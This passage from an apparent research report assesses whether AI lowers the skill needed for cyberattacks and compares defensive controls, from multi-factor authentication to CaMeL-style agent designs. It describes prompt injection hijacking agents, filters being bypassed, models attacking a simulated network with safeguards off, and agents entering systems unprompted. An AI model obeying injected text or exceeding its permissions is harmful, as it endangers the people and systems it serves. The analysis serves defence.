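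A contest run by the training company Hack The Box is a reason to be cautious about that inference. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents, competed on 36 challenges over three days. Experienced teams gained a lot from agents, but less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. The teams were not assigned at random, so those that used agents may have differed in other ways. The result is still plausible, because an expert can see when an agent has gone wrong and redirect it, while a beginner may let it continue for hours.

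EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) found a similar split between understanding and judgment in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. In the study, novices with AI understood code as well as experts did. But an attacker needs a vulnerability more than a general understanding of the program, and AI was least useful for finding vulnerabilities because its false alarms hurt people's performance.

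Two smaller studies address the question but do not answer it. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one beginner using an AI framework for almost a year and compared the results with those of the 29 people who had entered a contest the year before. With only one participant, the study cannot separate the effect of AI from that person's talent or a year of practice. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, used eight tasks that a novice attacker might attempt to test whether models from mid-2025 would help when someone split a harmful goal into harmless-looking steps. This measures how willing and able the models are to help, but not whether a novice could think of the steps or combine the results.

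### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how far the model and the way of using it could enable the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

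The scoring system adds points rather than multiplying them, so an account with working malicious software but no known victim still gets a high score. That is sensible for deciding whom to investigate first, but it also means, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The rise to 56 percent reflects more worrying use of Claude, and nobody knows how many more break-ins resulted.

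Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 69 percent had Claude help build their tools, while only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a network they had entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users, and moving between machines was the best indicator of a high-risk user. In the second half of the year, more users with low or moderate skill asked for help with live operations.

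Guru and colleagues argue that technical skill no longer separates dangerous users from the rest. After they removed skill from the score, skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the remaining points, accounting for about 8 percent of their variation. The number of techniques a user tried did not identify dangerous users any better. The median user tried 16, which five years earlier might have suggested a well-funded and experienced team.

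The low correlation supports the narrower claim that unskilled people in this group used Claude for seriously worrying work nearly as readily as skilled ones. It does not measure whether they succeeded as often. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and tools, which are an unreliable guide to it, and grading errors weaken any correlation. All 832 users had also been banned, so the sample leaves out the harmless majority, and a trait that separates dangerous users from harmless ones may vary little among the dangerous.

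The highest-scoring user was the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group scored 100 although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software the group built around Claude, which let the model carry out many stages of an attack without waiting for instructions. They call this orchestration and treat it as a replacement for skill. But designing such software takes skill, so an unskilled attacker would need to get it ready-made, like the free program in the FBI's November 2026 warning.

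The sample has limits that no scoring method can fix. It includes only accounts that Anthropic detected and banned, and only those whose activity the company could describe in detail. It also has no comparison group, so it cannot show what the users of the 832 accounts would have managed without Claude.

Better detection may explain part of the rise, as Guru and colleagues say. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.50 in the first half to about 1.28 in the second. If the mix of attackers had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times as likely to catch and include a higher-risk account, relative to a low-risk one. That is a large change for six months, so part of the rise is probably real. That part could still reflect better models as much as more dangerous people, because the score includes what the model can do.

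### The AI Security Institute's network tests

AISI has also tested what models can do with no human helping them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes attacks by three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

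| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The five hours in Constantin's title is the length of the fastest run, which cost about $50. The designers of AISI's earlier simulations had left a weak route for the model to find. Zero Energy had no such route, and the two successful models found their own by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools. AISI had not seen this in its simulated networks before.

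AI models have improved very quickly at simulated attacks. AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier simulated attack, on a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

Zero Energy was easier than a real attack by an amateur, partly because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not represent performance with safeguards on, as in public use. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on higher-risk security work and extra vetting for people who want fuller access. An amateur would have to get around those restrictions, steal a vetted user's account or find an equally good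 unrestricted model.

The network had automated security controls, but no staff were watching it. That matters a lot because the median successful run takes 15 hours, and a competent team might notice the intruder in the first two. The test did not measure how often a team would.

A setup mistake by AISI also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The test is therefore much better evidence about spreading through a network than about getting into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

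Other conditions could have made the models' task easier or harder. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also no employees to deceive.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about this particular network. If the runs were independent, a true success rate below about 78 percent would produce such a streak less than 5 percent of the time. But all twelve runs were against the same network, and another design might have stopped every one. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than this test required. That is true of the models' ability, but given the test conditions, the results are not a minimum for what the public can do with the models.

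Zero Energy is relevant here because a model that needs only a goal requires less skill from its user. The paper did not measure uplift, though, because it did not compare people with and without AI. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. If a beginner and an expert can both supply the goal, the beginner gains more, because the expert could already do much of the work. The median cost and time would also fit within OC1, RAND's amateur tier, but the starting position would not.

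AI agents under test have also entered outside systems without anyone instructing them to, which is a separate danger from misuse by amateurs.

### Multiplying the factors

Even a perfect trial would measure only one part of the harm, the chance that an attempt succeeds. AI may also change how many people try, how often they try and how much damage they do. The quantitative model that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 combines all four:

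expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success.

An attacker must complete every step, so his chance of success is the product of his chances at each one. If an attack has ten steps and he completes each 80 percent of the time, he succeeds about 11 percent of the time. If AI raises each step to 90 percent, he succeeds about 35 percent of the time, more than three times as often. For the same reason, one step that AI can't help with may cancel most of the gain.

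Murray and colleagues started from their baseline without AI. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, they asked nine security experts to estimate how the factors would change if attackers had AI that could solve certain test problems. For the other scenarios, Claude made the estimates while playing five invented experts. The researchers drew repeatedly from the ranges of these estimates to get a spread of possible totals.

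An invented example shows how the factors combine. None of the numbers below comes from data.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Harm per success | $20,000 | $24,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected yearly harm | $1.6 million | $12 million | 7.5 |

In this example, the total increases 7.5-fold, although no single factor increases more than 2.5-fold. Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues divide the increase among them by comparing their logarithms, which add. The chance of success accounts for about 45 percent of the increase, the number of attackers for 34 percent, attempts for 11 percent and harm per success for 9 percent.

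The factors can also offset each other. If AI draws in 1,000 newcomers who succeed 1 percent of the time, while the original 1,000 attackers improve to 5 percent, the average is 3 percent and the total is $7.2 million, not $12 million. Harm could therefore rise while the success rate falls, and a company that tracked only the rate might think it was becoming safer.

In the invented example, the chance of success changes more than any other factor because the example was built that way. Murray and colleagues found that the most important factor differed between scenarios, and a factor that was crucial in one could be insignificant in another. Their one consistent finding was that the number of attempts per attacker never contributed the most. The simulated experts' stated reason was that more attempts increase the risk of arrest and require more equipment.

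That finding may be the first to go out of date, because it rests on estimates about AI in October 2025, when a person still had to run each attack. The program in the FBI's warning works on many targets at once, so the number of attempts may now depend less on the attacker's time, although he still risks arrest.

AI increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest in the only scenario with OC1 attackers, in which amateurs deceive businesses by email. This was because AI could research the victims and write personalized messages. But across the scenarios, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. None of the scenarios covers an amateur attacking infrastructure.

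The model's totals deserve little trust. In the ransomware scenario, where both groups made estimates, the human experts' estimate of the increase in harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The model is more useful for helping people who disagree about the total find out which factor they disagree about.

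### Whether the skill barrier has gone

The novice with 14 victims, the banned accounts and now Zero Energy all support the view that AI has removed the skill barrier. In the Communications of the ACM article *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, Vakaris Noreika of the security company Nord Security argues that novices gain the most from AI because they start from nothing. Another specialist in the article objects that novices may not be able to afford the computing power for advanced models. A median cost of $168 largely removes that objection, at least for a model that a company hosts.

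There is less evidence that AI gives amateurs entirely new kinds of attack. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat security conference in August found attacks becoming faster and more numerous but using the same methods as before. The models in Zero Energy did original research, which suggests that this may change, though they did it in a simulation with the safeguards off.

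Lack of knowledge about the physical process is still a serious obstacle to attacking infrastructure. Ersin Uzun of the Rochester Institute of Technology told Communications of the ACM that attacks on industrial control systems need deep knowledge of the particular target, which AI tools alone may not have. This is consistent with the experience of the hacktivists who reached control screens but achieved little. A model can't supply the layout of a small town's plant unless someone has written it down, but an intruder in the utility's office network might find the engineering drawings and give them to the model, so the obstacle is lower than it was. Uzun expects more AI-driven attacks on industrial control systems. Zero Energy doesn't show whether AI can overcome this obstacle, because it simulated an office network with no pumps or valves to control.

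Lack of motive limits the number of attackers, and AI does little to change that. Most people who could now break into a system don't want to. But AI may enable many people at once who already wanted to and lacked the ability. Attackers' motives also affect how much harm they do. A thief has little reason to damage a water plant, since he would earn nothing from it, and a hacktivist may be satisfied with a video of the break-in.

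Fear of arrest is harder to assess. Using AI does not make a careless attacker more careful. Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that the man who breached 14 companies left gaping holes in his own work. Amateurs who understand that such mistakes can lead to arrest may stay away, but others don't think about the risk or live where the police will not pursue them. Arrest also tends to come late, as it did for Vitek Boden, caught after months of sewage spills, and Gary McKinnon, caught after more than a year in military networks. The threat of prison therefore probably does more to limit how many attacks a person carries out than to prevent the first one. That limit is considerably weaker if an AI agent can attack a hundred targets in the first attempt.

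## Which access controls held up

If more people can attack and fear of arrest stops few of them, defenders have to rely mainly on their own controls. The cases since 1983 show fairly clearly where a missing control let someone in. They are much weaker evidence of where a control worked, because failed logins rarely make the news. Better evidence comes from measurements across many accounts or organizations, and from authorized tests, where the testers know about their failures as well as their successes.

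### Strong and multi-factor authentication

A strong password resists guessing, and a second factor can stop an attacker who has only a stolen password. The 414s, Gary McKinnon and the attackers at Aliquippa got in through factory-set or weak passwords. The 600 firewalls attacked in 2026 had no second factor. At the Mexican water utility, a single good password withstood Claude's automated guesses.

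Multi-factor authentication has the best-measured effect of any control in this section. In *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that it cut the risk of compromise by 99.22 percent across business accounts, and by 98.56 percent for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. Attackers would still take over about 14 of every 1,000 leaked accounts that they would have compromised without it. Microsoft sells the product it measured, and companies that turn it on may be more careful in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller, but it would have to be much smaller to change the conclusion that this control held up.

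The choice of second factor matters most against an attacker who has picked a particular victim. Google reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message stopped all automated attacks on its users' accounts and 96 percent of bulk phishing, but only 76 percent of targeted attacks. Physical security keys stopped every attack of all three types.

Many of the remaining failures involve people. In 2022 a teenager got into Uber's systems after a contractor who had received repeated login requests on his phone approved one. If the Justice Department hacker's story is true, an employee there gave him a code. A physical security key would probably have prevented both break-ins, because its owner has no code to read out and cannot approve a login remotely.

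### Taking control devices off the internet

Attackers can't try passwords on a controller they can't reach, so staff who need remote access first connect to a gateway that checks who they are. The owners had skipped this step at Aliquippa, Muleshoe and Bremanger, and at the American utilities attacked in July 2026. Hale Center unplugged its system during a flood of login attempts and kept the attackers out.

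The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint cyber security advisory on pro-Russia hacktivists conducting opportunistic attacks* lists reducing exposure as its first recommendation. It also advises owners to separate viewing from control, so that someone who only needs to read a tank's level cannot change it, and to set alerts for values outside the safe range. Both measures still help if an intruder gets in another way.

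Owners can act quickly once somebody alerts them. In October 2024 the security company Censys found nearly 400 control screens for American water facilities on the internet, including 40 that anyone could operate without a password. Censys told the EPA and the manufacturer, and by May 2025 fewer than 6 percent were still open to the public. This shows that restricting access is practical, but not how many attacks it prevented. The cleanup covered only one group of devices, and attackers found many others in 2026.

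The case for taking exposed devices off the internet rests more on logic than on measurement, but the logic is hard to fault. Nearly all the hacktivists who changed settings on pumps and valves got in through an exposed device. This control would not have stopped the intruder in Monterrey, who was already inside the office network.

### Patching

Installing patches, which fix flaws the software's maker knows about, stopped some of the firewall attacker's attempts, according to his own notes. The Solar Sunrise teenagers and, by the FBI's account, ShinyHunters both got in through flaws for which patches were already available.

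*Software Updates Strategies* (2022), by Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, estimates how delaying software updates affects the odds of compromise. The researchers collected data on 350 campaigns that 86 hacking groups ran between 2008 and 2020, and worked out which would have succeeded against organizations that updated at different speeds. Most campaigns used publicly known flaws. Compared with an organization that updated at once, one that waited a month had 4.9 times the odds of compromise, and one that waited three months had 9.1 times. Even immediate updating left an attacked organization open to between 14 and 33 percent of the campaigns.

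These figures come from comparing dates, not from observing real companies, and most of the groups were state-backed. Patching should protect better against low-skill attackers, who by definition rely on known weaknesses. But AI now shortens the time between a flaw's announcement and a working attack, so a month's delay in patching is probably riskier than it was in 2020.

In the study, an organization could install only the updates that fixed publicly known flaws, about 12 percent of the total, without significantly changing its odds of being compromised. This is especially useful for operational technology (OT), where every update may mean a shutdown.

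### Segmentation

Segmentation limits how far an intruder can go after the first break-in. Investigators at Rome Laboratory used it during an intrusion to confine the two hackers to one subnetwork. In Monterrey, a server connected the office network to the operational technology (OT) network, so the boundary depended on that server's password. The password's strength would not have mattered if there had been no route between the two networks.

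No public study separates the effect of segmentation from that of the other precautions a careful organization takes. The closest evidence is a single test in 2022, when a CISA team broke into a large infrastructure organization at its request, moved between its sites and reached machines next to its most sensitive business systems. Multifactor authentication kept the team out of one of these systems, and the team ran out of time on another. The internal boundaries therefore slowed skilled testers but did not stop them. An amateur might have given up earlier, as the firewall attacker usually did, but an amateur with a good AI agent might not have.

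### Separate classified networks

Separating a classified network from the internet is the strictest form of segmentation, and it leaves people on the internet with no ordinary way to send data to that network. No public evidence shows that the 414s, Markus Hess, the Solar Sunrise teenagers, Jonathan James or McKinnon entered a classified network.

Other kinds of attacker have got around the separation. In 2008 an infected flash drive carried a foreign intelligence agency's software onto American classified networks. Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman arrested in 2023, posted secret documents in an online chat group. He needed no hacking skill because he already had a clearance and a login on the classified side.

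A 2026 test raised doubts about the security of the systems behind the boundary. At a Senate hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into nearly every classified American system within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an unnamed official later said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had run the test together and that the model had found vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

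Warner's version is second-hand and the official's is anonymous. The official's is safer to use because it makes a narrower claim and includes a distinction that Warner's remark leaves out. Neither account specifies what access the model had at the start. If the agencies connected it to the classified systems, it never had to cross the boundary that has kept amateurs out.

The chance that an outsider breaches a classified system can be written as

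P(breach) = P(reaches it) × P(succeeds once there).

Forty years without a known amateur breach show that an amateur has little chance of both reaching these systems and compromising them, but not which of the two steps is harder. The Mythos test suggests that compromising a system once it has been reached is easier than people assumed, at least for someone with a very capable model. The good record therefore probably owes more to the systems' separation from outside networks than to their own security. That makes anything that helps an attacker reach them more dangerous, such as a careless file transfer, a disloyal employee with a model, or an AI agent on SIPRNet that reads documents from outside.

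### Monitoring

Monitoring, which means recording what happens on a network and having somebody respond when it looks wrong, has a poor record. Military sites noticed 4 percent of DISA's successful test attacks in the 1990s, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency took about nine weeks to learn of James's intrusion. CISA described the organization it tested in 2022 as having a mature security program, yet the organization did not detect the test team, even when the team deliberately tried to set off a response.

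Detection has become faster. The security company Mandiant reported that, in the intrusions it investigated, the median time before the victim found out fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024, partly because extortionists tell their victims about the intrusion. But 11 days is still too slow to stop the hacking program in the FBI's November 2026 warning, which sometimes gained administrator-level access in under three hours.

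Dragos recommends monitoring inside control networks, which is sensible for an operator that has already dealt with passwords and exposed devices. A small town that can afford only one of these measures should start with the exposed devices, because it may have nobody on duty at night to read the alarms.

### Manual fallback

Staff who can run the equipment by hand can take back control of the process without defeating the intruder. Manual operation shortens the time staff take to reverse a harmful change (R in the water cases). It kept water flowing at Aliquippa and Plymouth, while about 180 households in County Mayo lost water for two days.

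Manual control has also worked against a state. In December 2015, attackers linked to Russia opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours.

These are individual cases, and nobody has measured how often manual operation fails. Manual operation works best when staff have hours to respond and still know how to run the process by hand. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in an outage. Adopting a usually reliable AI tool could therefore weaken a utility's best fallback.

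### Official guidance on AI in OT and on agents

Agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in operational technology on December 3, 2025. Their most useful recommendation is that the plant should send copies of its readings out to the AI system, which should have no standing connection back in. In the agencies' example, a model with read-only access to plant data predicts which equipment will need maintenance, and staff decide how to respond. An outsider who hijacked that model could make it give bad advice but could not use it to open a valve.

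CISA and its partners also wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. If an AI system does act on equipment, they want safe limits, points where a person must intervene, and a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control. They warn that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice them.

According to the NSA (2026), guidance on agents followed on April 30, 2026, and covers the defense sector. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

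A week earlier, a Pentagon official had announced that staff had built 100,000 agents on a platform certified for sensitive unclassified information. The NSA is part of the same department. The two positions are compatible if most of those agents only draft text, but the department has not published enough to show that they do.

Both documents record expert judgment. Neither reports a trial in which organizations that followed the advice suffered fewer incidents than those that did not.

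### Identity, permissions and logs for agents

The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register of approved agents. Systems would refuse any agent not on the register. If WIRED's sources are right, the contractor's agent inside the Pentagon network used login credentials he had given it, the arrangement this control is meant to replace. An agent with its own identity is easier to notice in the logs, and an administrator can switch it off without locking out a person.

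A register helps only if systems enforce it, because staff may not declare every agent they use. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82 percent of enterprises had AI agents they had not known about. Token Security, a security company with an interest in the result, commissioned the survey, but even half that figure would be a serious gap.

Least privilege limits what a hijacked agent can do. In one of the agencies' examples, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments, and these actions appear in the logs as the normal work of a trusted agent. The agencies recommend checking permissions again at every request and issuing credentials that expire when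 the task is done.

Restricting an agent's permissions has an advantage over relying on the model to resist manipulation. A well-trained model refuses most injected instructions, but not all. An account without permission to send money cannot send it, however persuasive the text, unless the permission system has a flaw. However, an agent with almost no permissions is of little use, so owners are tempted to add more.

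Logs are used after an incident. The agencies advise making sure that agents cannot alter their own logs and that a person reviews any request to delete records before it is carried out. They also concede that agents' logs are so long and repetitive that important events are hard to find. Logging would have resolved some of the questions about the Army's NGC2 prototype, but it would not have stopped anyone from opening a file.

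### Human approval

When approval is required, the agent proposes an action and a person decides whether it happens. For physical equipment, this has a large advantage over monitoring because the check comes before the change. It therefore works even where staff would have only seconds to reverse the change, as with tram points.

The usual objection to requiring approval is that people start approving requests out of habit. AI Now raised this objection about security agents, and a contractor at Uber did approve a request because the requests kept coming. CISA and its partners describe a related problem in control rooms, where false alarms from an AI system tire and distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

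Research on browser warnings suggests that the objection is right about badly designed approvals but too pessimistic about good ones. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, which often appeared on harmless sites. They clicked past only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings. The design of the warnings and the number of false alarms probably both affected which ones users heeded.

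Operators have more time to check each request when an agent sends fewer of them. With 20 minutes to spare in a shift, an operator has six seconds for each of 200 requests, or four minutes for each of five. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise owners to sort actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require approval where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

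Even an attentive approver can miss a hijacked action if they see only the agent's own explanation. In the 2026 hijacking contest, most successful attacks had to leave no sign in the agent's reply to the user. The approver should therefore see the exact action and the original source behind it. No published trial measures how many hijacked actions human approvers catch in a military or industrial setting, so the value of human approval there is unknown. The agencies still recommend it, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice in August after an agent behaved in an unintended way.

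### Why filters are weaker

A filter inspects text before the agent reads it and removes or blocks anything that looks like an attack. It has to classify text by its meaning, and it can get this wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, argue that every new detector leads to a new way around it, so filtering guarantees nothing. The official guidance on agents is milder but also treats this protection as incomplete, saying that input controls "partially mitigate" common risks.

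Filters also flag harmless messages by mistake. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 messages a day, ten of them hostile, and the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Staff would get about 50 false alarms a day and at most ten real ones, and they might soon stop checking closely. Filters are still worth having because they are cheap and stop crude attacks, which amateurs are most likely to copy, but they are a poor choice as the only barrier protecting an agent with important permissions.

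### CaMeL

Some hostile text will get through, so another approach is to keep it from determining the agent's actions. A 2025 paper describes several such designs, all of which restrict what an agent can do to make it more resistant to prompt injection. The best-studied design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models.

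Suppose a manager asks an agent to find an engineer's address in some meeting notes and send her the maintenance schedule. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the manager's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the address and sends the schedule to it.
2. A second model reads the notes and returns the address. It has no tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.
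3. The software that runs the program labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks those labels against the owner's rules and allows or refuses the action.

If the notes contain an instruction to delete the manager's calendar, nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes anything. The planning model wrote it from trusted material only:

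plan = f(user's request, descriptions of the tools).

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can affect which planned branch the program takes but cannot add an action outside the plan, even if the second model fails to recognize an attack. Hostile notes could still supply a false address, so CaMeL also needs the labels and rules in steps 3 and 4. For example, a rule might block sending the schedule to any address that came from an untrusted document.

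### What CaMeL costs

The planning model has to write its program without seeing the material, so it cannot adjust when a document turns out to be different from what it expected. The rules block some legitimate work too. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, the test set that CAISI also used, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Later researchers found larger losses:

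| Test | Comparison | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, 16 banking tasks, two models | CaMeL with its rules off, then on | 67% and 71% with rules off; 37.5% for both with rules on |
| *SecureClaw*, 97 office, banking and travel tasks | A rival design, then CaMeL | 59 tasks, then 29 |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, 112 industrial tasks, five models | No CaMeL, then CaMeL | 21.6 points lower on average |
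| Foerster and colleagues, agents that operate a computer screen | Leading agents, then a design based on CaMeL | Up to 57% of the leading agents' performance |

Garby and colleagues ran each banking task only three times, so their percentages are rough. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the 588 attacked runs that finished, although about a third of the planned runs did not finish. With the rules off, five attacks succeeded in 622 runs, or 0.8 percent. Separating the two models therefore accounted for most of the protection in this test. The rules stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks, which might not be worthwhile for a bank but might be for an agent that can change a pump's settings.

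*SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a competing system designed by the same researchers who ran the tests, and they had to adapt CaMeL to their own test setup. The adaptation may partly explain CaMeL's low figure for completed tasks. But none of their 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, and they had no reason to exaggerate its security.

Better models lose less performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that the two strongest models they tested lost 13.4 points on the industrial tasks, compared with 21.6 for all five. This is probably because stronger models are better at planning for documents they have not seen.

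### Where CaMeL's guarantee ends

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several protected agents work together, because one agent's untrusted data may reach the next agent as a trusted instruction. In their tests, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent succeeded when each agent had its own copy. The researchers then made the agents pass instructions and data separately, and none of 4,745 attacks succeeded. This change lowered the completion rate for industrial tasks by another 3.2 percentage points.

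Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's data tracking that could leak private information. They built a replacement whose tracking they could prove correct, but it still failed in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, both times on a task in which the user had asked the agent to make the payment specified in a document. Separating instructions from data does not help when a user tells an agent to follow a document that an attacker wrote. An agent that carries out work orders sent by email would have the same weakness.

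Agents that operate a computer screen are harder to protect because they have to look before each click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write out many possible branches in advance, with about 41 tool calls per plan instead of five. An attacker still could not add an action, but a misleading image could steer the agent down the wrong branch. Similarly, if the plan in a water plant is to open a valve when the tank is low, someone who can falsify the level can get the valve opened, so the controller would still need its own limits.

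Owners can also check a plan before any of it runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, a project that included Norwegian defense researchers, translate CaMeL's program into a mathematical model and test every path through it against written rules. One of their rules concerns cutting a computer off from the network:

always (computer isolated ⇒ response team approved it).

If any path breaks the rule, the system rejects the plan and shows the planning model which path failed, so the model can add the missing approval. The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it treats loops cautiously. It can ensure that a plan requires approval, but not that the person thinks before approving.

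All these results come from simulated tasks. No public account describes a military or utility using CaMeL, so outsiders can't tell how often these organizations would turn off its rules to get more work done.

### The controls compared

Each rating below reflects both how well the control has worked and how good the evidence is. A "strong" rating requires measurements on real systems, and those measurements must be consistent with the known cases.

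| Control | Record | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Cuts account takeovers by about 99%; fails mainly when people share codes or approve false requests | Strong, though the main figures come from companies that sell it |
| Taking control devices off the internet | Closes the route that most hacktivists used to reach pumps and valves | Moderate; consistent cases, but no measured effect on attacks |
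| Patching | Waiting a month multiplies the odds of compromise by 4.9 | Moderate; calculated from past campaigns |
| Segmentation | Slowed CISA's testers but did not stop them | Weak; no study isolates its effect |
| Separate classified networks | No publicly known entry by an amateur outsider; insiders and a foreign service got around them | Moderate; long record, but the 2026 test found flaws behind the boundary |
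| Monitoring | Often late, and sometimes missed everything | Strong that it often fails; weak on how much good monitoring helps |
| Manual fallback | Kept water flowing in several towns, but not in County Mayo | Moderate; a few well-documented cases |
| Separate identity and logging for agents | No public case in which they stopped an attack | Weak; expert judgment |
| Least privilege for agents | Limits the damage whatever the model does | Moderate; sound reasoning, few measurements |
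| Human approval of agents' actions | Works before the harm, but people may approve by habit | Weak; indirect evidence from browser warnings and login requests |
| Filters | Stop some attacks and guarantee nothing | Moderate that they are not enough alone |
| CaMeL and similar designs | Blocked nearly all test attacks, at a large cost in completed tasks | Moderate; good in simulations, untested in public use |
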